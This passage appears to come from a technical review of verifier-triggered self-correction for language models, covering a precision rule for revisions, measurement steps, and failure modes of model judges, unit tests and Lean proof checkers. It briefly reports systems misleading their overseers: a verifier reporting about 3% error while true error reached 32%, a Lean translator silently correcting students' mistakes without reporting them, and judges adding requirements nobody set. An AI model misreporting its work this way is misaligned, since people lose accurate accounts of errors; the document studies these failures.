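Rajput and colleagues explain why running a loop for longer doesn't remove accepted errors. They divide wrong answers into those the verifier can detect and those it can't. The loop corrects only answers the verifier rejects, so only the first group shrinks. If a share q₀ of answers is wrong at the start and the verifier accepts a share β₀ of those, the share of wrong answers approaches q₀β₀. With 20 wrong answers in 100 and a false acceptance rate of 30%, six errors remain even if the loop repairs every answer it rejects and never damages a correct one.

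If the verifier's errors were independent flips, a wrong answer with a 30% chance of passing each check would have about a 0.2% chance of passing five, so a loop that rechecked everything would eventually find nearly all six wrong answers. But if the verifier accepts those six for a reason, such as sharing the misunderstanding behind them, it will accept them every time.

The argument was developed for a training loop in which a weaker model answers, a stronger model replaces the answers that the verifier rejects, and the weaker model learns from the replacements. In one simulation, 43.8% of answers were wrong at the start and the verifier accepted 76.4% of those, so the formula predicts that 33.4% of answers will stay wrong. The simulated loop ended with 24.9% wrong, because learning from the errors the verifier caught also fixed some that it had accepted. A loop without training doesn't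 get this benefit, because revising one answer doesn't improve the others.

Experiments with real language models could not confirm the floor, because training on the rejected answers made the cheap models worse. The verifier did not detect this decline, and its estimate of the error rate in the delivered answers stayed at about 3% in every round, while the true rate ranged from 14% to 32%.

In training, too, knowing a verifier's error rates may not be enough to correct for its errors. According to Gupta and Joshi, random flips mostly slow a model's learning, and adjusting for the known error rates can partly compensate. When the wrong labels came from the model's own mistakes, one such adjustment failed even with the true error rates.

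## When is a model's judgement good enough to trigger a revision?

Real verifiers make more mistakes on some answers than on others, so a published error rate is a poor guide to whether a particular verifier should trigger revisions. A deployer can instead measure the verifier's precision, which is the share of the answers it flags as wrong that really are wrong. The hypothetical verifier from the first section flagged 44 answers, 28 of which were wrong, so its precision is 64%.

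### The precision rule

Suppose the verifier flags N answers and a share π of them are wrong. A second attempt repairs N·π·c answers and damages N·(1 − π)·d, so replacing the flagged answers raises accuracy when

π·c > (1 − π)·d, or π > d / (c + d)

With c = 0.4 and d = 0.5, the required precision is 56%, so the invented verifier is good enough. If the second attempt repaired only 10% of wrong answers, the required precision would be 83% and the same verifier would do harm. For plain regeneration with randomly distributed verifier errors, precision must exceed 1 − p, the share of all answers that are wrong, which is equivalent to J being above zero.

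For a simulated verifier, the break-even noise rate also shows whether a correction round helps. The precision rule is easier to use in practice because it requires labels only for the flagged answers. The other answers don't change, so they don't affect whether the round helps.

The rule gives equal weight to repairing a wrong answer and breaking a correct one. If breaking a correct answer matters λ times as much as repairing a wrong one, the required precision becomes λd/(c + λd). The rule also ignores the cost of the extra model calls.

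The recovery and damage rates have to come from the flagged answers. Guo and colleagues instead estimated them by repairing every draft in a calibration set of financial questions, and got break-even points of 40%, 44% and 54% on their three benchmarks. Among the drafts their system selected for repair, the recovery and damage rates of 20.3% and 5.3% imply a break-even point of about 21%. These figures are averages over several models, but they suggest that repair was much safer for the selected drafts than for drafts in general.

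### A detector that barely passes

In October 2026, Hegde applied the rule to the LLaMA-2-7B-chat retries described earlier, without using a language model to judge the answers. A program extracted the equations from each solution, and an algebra system checked them. A classifier combined the result with other signs of error, such as a number in the question that the solution never used.

Of the 540 answers that the classifier flagged, 473 were wrong, a precision of 87.6%. Retries corrected 12.3% of the wrong answers and damaged 74.6% of the correct ones, so the classifier needed a precision above 85.9% for retries to raise accuracy. It exceeded that threshold by 1.7 points, so accuracy rose only from 27.8% to 28.4%, a gain of eight questions out of 1,319 (p = 0.50).

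Each false alarm did about six times as much harm as a justified flag did good. If a damaged answer counted twice as much as a repaired one, the detector would need 92% precision, which it does not reach.

Hegde used 1,500 training questions to choose how many answers to flag. On those questions, retries repaired 16.1% of wrong answers and damaged 76.5% of correct ones, so the required precision was 82.6%.

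| Share of answers flagged | Precision | Expected net gain (answers) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97.3% | +20.4 |
| 20% | 95.7% | +36.3 |
| 40% | 90.7% | +44.7 |
| 50% | 88.0% | +37.4 |
| 70% | 82.1% | −5.0 |
| 100% | 71.2% | −158.5 |

Flagging half the answers still satisfies the rule, but it gains less than flagging 40%. Only about 77% of the extra 150 flagged answers are wrong, so retrying them loses more than it gains. A deployer setting a threshold should therefore apply the rule to the next group of answers to be flagged, as well as to the whole flagged set.

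The expected gain at 40% was three percentage points, five times the actual gain on the test set. Precision and the repair rate were both lower on the test set. Each retry used a diagnosis of what had gone wrong, which was almost always right on the training questions but only 59% of the time on the test questions.

### Why better detection would not have helped much

In 67.1% of the wrong solutions, every equation was true. In one question, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four, and sells the rest for $2 each. The model multiplied 16 by 3 to get 48, subtracted 3 and then 4, and doubled the remaining 41 to get $82. The arithmetic is right, but the first multiplication makes no sense, and the correct answer is $18. The detector did not flag this solution.

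In 47.5% of the failures in the training data, the arithmetic was sound but the plan was wrong or the question was misread. The detector flagged 12% of the wrong-plan solutions and 18.3% of the correct ones, so a flag was evidence that a solution was correct rather than wrongly planned.

Hegde's second check turned the solution into a formula, changed one number in the question, and compared the formula's result with the model's answer to the new question. With Janet's price changed to $5 an egg, the formula gave $205 but the model answered $450, so the check rejected the solution. Across the 847 questions where this procedure worked, it rejected 83.6% of wrong answers and 45.5% of correct ones.

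This second check discriminates better than the first (J = 0.38 compared with 0.31), but only 80% of the answers it rejected were wrong, below the required 85.9%. At the measured repair and damage rates, retrying all 606 rejected answers would have lost about 32 correct answers. Hegde therefore used the check only to support an answer, never to trigger a retry. The best policy that used it to choose between the first answer and the retry gained 15 questions, which is still not significant (p = 0.09).

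The low repair rate also limits the gain from a perfect detector, which Hegde estimates at 66 questions. Doubling the repair rate with the existing detector would have gained as much, and raising it to 50% would have gained 187.

The repair rate was low because at most 16% of the failed solutions began correctly and then stated a false equation. For the rest, a retry was effectively a new attempt at a question the model had just failed. A stronger model may make more isolated errors that it can fix, so the balance between detection and repair has to be measured for each system.

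### Measuring a verifier before using it

Reitich recommends logging whether each answer is correct before and after every correction step. Combined with the verifier's verdicts, such a log gives all four rates:

1. Fix the model, the verifier, both prompts, and the rule for marking an answer correct.
2. Draw a random sample of questions from the intended use, collect first answers, and label each one correct or wrong.
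3. Run the verifier on every answer and record its verdict. This gives the false acceptance rate (a) and the false rejection rate (r).
4. Correct every flagged answer and label the result by the same rule. This gives the repair rate (c) and the damage rate (d).
5. Calculate an interval for each rate and for the difference between the numbers of repaired and damaged answers.
6. Compare the final accuracy with that of leaving every answer alone, and with that of correcting every answer.
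7. Confirm the result on questions that played no part in choosing the prompts or the threshold.
8. Repeat the measurement when the model, the verifier, a prompt or the mix of tasks changes.

Correcting some of the accepted answers as well makes it possible to predict what a stricter verifier would do.

The intervals are often wide, because each rate depends on only part of the sample. Suppose a model gets 950 of 1,000 answers right, and its verifier has a false acceptance rate of 30%. Only 35 of the 50 wrong answers reach the correction step. If the model repairs 14 of them, the repair rate is 40%, with a 95% interval from about 26% to 56%. Seeing no damage in a small sample is also weak evidence that the damage rate is low. If none of 30 falsely rejected answers becomes wrong, the true damage rate could still be almost 10%.

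An approximate 95% interval for the net change is the number of repairs minus the number of damaged answers, plus or minus twice the square root of the sum of the two counts. For Hegde's gain of eight, the interval runs from a loss of about 12 to a gain of about 28. At the same rates of repair and damage, the gain would need roughly 8,600 questions to reach significance.

A small change in the prompt can make old measurements useless. Reitich had Llama 3.2 revise 357 short programs that already passed their tests, and it broke 28 of them. On the same programs and tests, Llama 3.2 broke 100 when the prompt also included help written by a Mistral model.

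The break-even point can depend more on the task than on the model. In experiments by Guo and colleagues, the break-even points for three open-weight models differed by at most four percentage points within a benchmark, but the averages for the three benchmarks ranged from 40% to 54%. Changing the answering model also requires measuring the verifier again, because *Variation in Verification* found that how well verifiers catch errors depends strongly on which model made them.

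### Two small changes with different causes

In September 2026, Zhang published paired records for two models whose GSM8K scores hardly changed when they were asked to revise. Phi-4-reasoning-plus went from 1,220 correct answers to 1,216. It corrected 27 wrong answers but changed 31 correct answers to wrong ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Revising everything means flagging every answer, so the precision here is the share of first answers that were wrong, or 7.5%. The repair rate was 27% and the damage rate 2.5%, which gives a required precision of 8.5%. If those rates held among the flagged answers, a verifier only slightly better than random selection would have produced a gain. Hegde's system, in contrast, needed a precision of 86%.

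The Phi-4 rates may not describe revision in normal use, because about half of the first solutions and two fifths of the revised ones reached a 1,024-token limit before the model had finished reasoning. The model had to answer anyway, so some changes in its answers may only reflect where the reasoning was cut off.

OLMo-3-7B had 533 correct answers both before and after self-correction, with no repairs and no damage. Its prompt asked it to keep or change each answer. The model explicitly kept 869 answers, and the scoring rule kept another 432 by default. The remaining 18 did not go through this rule, and none of them changed between right and wrong. The zero damage rate therefore can't be used to predict what would happen if OLMo revised its answers, so the log should include the number of flags.

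Zhang's results also show why step 6 needs two comparisons. On Corr2Cause, a set of questions about inferring causes from correlations, revising every answer raised Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B's accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, while a learned rule for choosing which answers to revise left it at 56.1%. On BoolQ, revising every answer lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while selective revision raised it to 86.0%.

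Zhang also reports on a selection procedure that chose one of the three policies for each of 82 combinations of model and task. In ten combinations, the chosen policy did worse than leaving the answers alone. Zhang treats the selective revision results as exploratory because the surviving records don't show that all the test questions were separate from the data used to develop the rules.

### When the verifier supplies the answer

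The July 2026 chemistry study by Polat and colleagues changed the repair step as well as the verdict, because its verifier supplied the correct value from a database. Wrong formulas fell from 22% to about 4% overall, but the size of the fall varied across the four models.

| Model | Wrong formulas before | Wrong formulas after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 46% | 1% |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 20% | 2% |
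| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 0% |

Nearly all of the gain came from the two open-weight models, which had more errors to fix. With a repair rate of 97%, a precision of 51% would be enough for revision to fix more answers than it breaks, even if every false alarm turned a correct answer into a wrong one.

Without a reference value, the results were much worse. When the models criticised their own estimates of formation energy (the energy released or absorbed when a compound forms from its elements), they corrected 35 wrong estimates but made 55 correct ones wrong. Polat and colleagues also tried flagging estimates when repeated samples disagreed. Flagging raised the share of errors caught from 19% to about 94%, but accuracy did not improve. For Claude Sonnet 5, only 28% of the flagged values were wrong, and the models often replaced one wrong value with another.

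The model also has to judge the final answer, not just the claims behind it. On 52 tasks that used a formula or energy to work out something else, such as a molar mass, checking only the underlying claims changed final accuracy from 83% to 80%, a difference that could be due to chance. In an audit of 205 flags, 203 concerned claims that didn't affect the final answer. When the researchers added a check of the final quantity, accuracy rose to 90%.

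### What each kind of verdict still gets wrong

| Source of the verdict | Wrong answers it may accept | Correct answers it may reject |
|---|---|---|
| The same model | Errors caused by a misunderstanding it still has | Answers it doubts when asked to check |
| A second model | Errors it would also make, and incomplete answers | Answers that lack something the task never required |
| Unit tests | Programs that fail only on untested inputs | Valid programs that fail an unjustified test |
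| Reference data | Claims it doesn't cover or can't read | Values based on a different convention |
| A formal proof checker | A valid proof of the wrong statement | A sound argument translated into a false statement |

The error rates in the previous section show that models often accept their own mistakes. Asking a model for several verdicts doesn't remove the problem. Samanta and colleagues compared four rules for starting a revision, averaging the results over their models and benchmarks.

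| A revision starts if | Wrong answers flagged | Correct answers flagged | Wrong answers fixed | Correct answers broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single check rejects the answer | 68.3% | 33.1% | 6.2% | 10.9% |
| Any of nine checks rejects it | 94.6% | 69.1% | 8.1% | 21.4% |
| Most of nine checks reject it | 70.2% | 30.1% | 6.3% | 12.7% |
| All nine checks reject it | 34.7% | 5.4% | 3.5% | 6.0% |

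The last two columns give shares of all wrong or all correct first answers. With any of these rules, revision would help only if more than about 63% of the first answers were wrong.

Samanta and colleagues' net gain depended on a safeguard that returned the first answer if the loop ended without the model accepting one. Without it, loops that ran out of attempts turned 77% of initially correct answers wrong, compared with 2.5% for loops that ended in acceptance. Like VRR-Guard, the safeguard limits the damage without requiring estimates of error rates.

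Using a second model as the judge helps to the extent that it makes different mistakes from the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both answer a question wrongly, they tend to give the same wrong answer. This tendency is stronger between accurate models and between models from the same developer, so a strong second model is less independent than it may seem.

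Frontier judges can still differ a good deal in which items they misjudge. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 check work against lists of requirements. The sets of items they misjudged overlapped by only 16% on research tasks and 21% on coding. The judges wrongly accepted some work because they treated partial evidence as complete, and wrongly rejected some because they added requirements. GPT-5.4, for example, often treated optional conditions in coding tasks as compulsory. These results are compatible with the finding that models share wrong answers to questions, because they concern mistakes in judging someone else's work.

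Unit tests check only the behaviour that someone thought to test. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reviews an audit of 877 program changes that had passed the tests used by SWE-bench Verified. Running all the developers' available tests showed that 68 of the changes were wrong. Comparing each change with the developers' own fix on generated inputs revealed suspicious differences in 260, most of which the developers' tests had missed. But a difference is not always an error. Of 77 suspicious changes reviewers examined, 22 were wrong, four were correct, and 51 remained uncertain.

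The software that runs the tests can make mistakes too. In another audit covered by the same review, repairing only the program that reads the test logs changed 79 recorded results on SWE-bench Verified. *Decided or Open?* (2026) proposes a way to detect false rejections without rerunning any programs. Language models often reproduce a developer's fix exactly, and such a copy should pass as long as the fix lies entirely within the code the model replaced. The share of these copies recorded as failures therefore estimates how often the test set-up rejects a correct program.

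Tests written by a model need a separate check. *VerifierBench* (2026) examines 16 model-written test programs that contained unjustified requirements. Eight had passed the model's own trial runs because the trial solutions all happened to meet those requirements. In one case, no trial solution edited a certain type of file, so the trials could not reveal that the test program wrongly ruled out such edits. A test program needs trials on correct solutions that take a different approach, because more trials of the same kind would not have exposed the error.

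Polat and colleagues first checked the models' answers for band gaps, a property of semiconductors and insulators, against a database of calculated values. The verifier flagged 116 answers, but 107 of them were correct. The models had given experimental values, which are typically one to two electronvolts higher than the calculated ones. The verifier's precision was therefore only 8%, and replacing the flagged answers would mostly have swapped good values for worse ones. Accepting either kind of value removed all the apparent errors.

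Checks against reference data can also miss errors because of formatting. Claude Haiku 4.5 got half of its molecular formulas wrong, but the verifier caught almost none of these errors because the model wrote the numbers as subscript characters, which the extraction program could not read.

**Formal proof checkers.** Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs, and a small program called its kernel checks every step. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) explains that the kernel establishes with mathematical certainty that a proof supports its formal statement. The kernel does not check whether that statement means the same as the original problem.

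*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates this with the theorem that a continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. One translation leaves out the condition that the set is not empty. The formal statement is then false, because a function on an empty set has no maximum, so no correct argument can prove it. Another translation reverses the order of "for every" and "there exists". It then means only that for every point there is some point with a value at least as high, which is trivially true because a point can be compared with itself. The first mistake would lead to a false rejection and the second to a false acceptance, even though the kernel works correctly in both cases.

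Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on five widely used Lean benchmarks and their variants, about 10,000 problems in all. The checks produced 4,833 warnings. Many of these may be harmless, but 398 were mechanically confirmed as defects, for example by a counterexample to the statement or by showing that nothing can satisfy its conditions.

Translation errors can be more common when the original reasoning is wrong. *LeanSide* (2026) translates students' proofs into Lean step by step. Experts judged the translation unfaithful for 2% of correct steps and almost 19% of incorrect ones. In 12 cases, a student had made a small error, such as leaving out a matrix transpose, and Lean could not process the step as written. The system adjusted the translation until Lean could process it, which corrected the student's error without reporting it. A checker that sees only the corrected version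 may accept a step that was wrong.

The same difficulty arises when a model must write a formal specification of what a program should do. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) built verified specifications for the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified and tested Claude Opus 4.8. About a quarter of the model's changes that passed every hidden test still failed on some input the specification covered. Giving the model a correct specification raised the share of issues it resolved from 85.0% to 95.1%.

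When the model had to write its own specification, it did no better than without one. Only 56% of those specifications passed an audit, and most of the failures covered only part of the required behaviour. (The paper also reports failure rates of 51% for specifications of resolved issues and 92% for those of unresolved ones, which would put the overall pass rate nearer 43%.) A deployer who relies on a proof checker therefore also needs to measure translation errors, by having people compare a sample of formal statements with the original requests.
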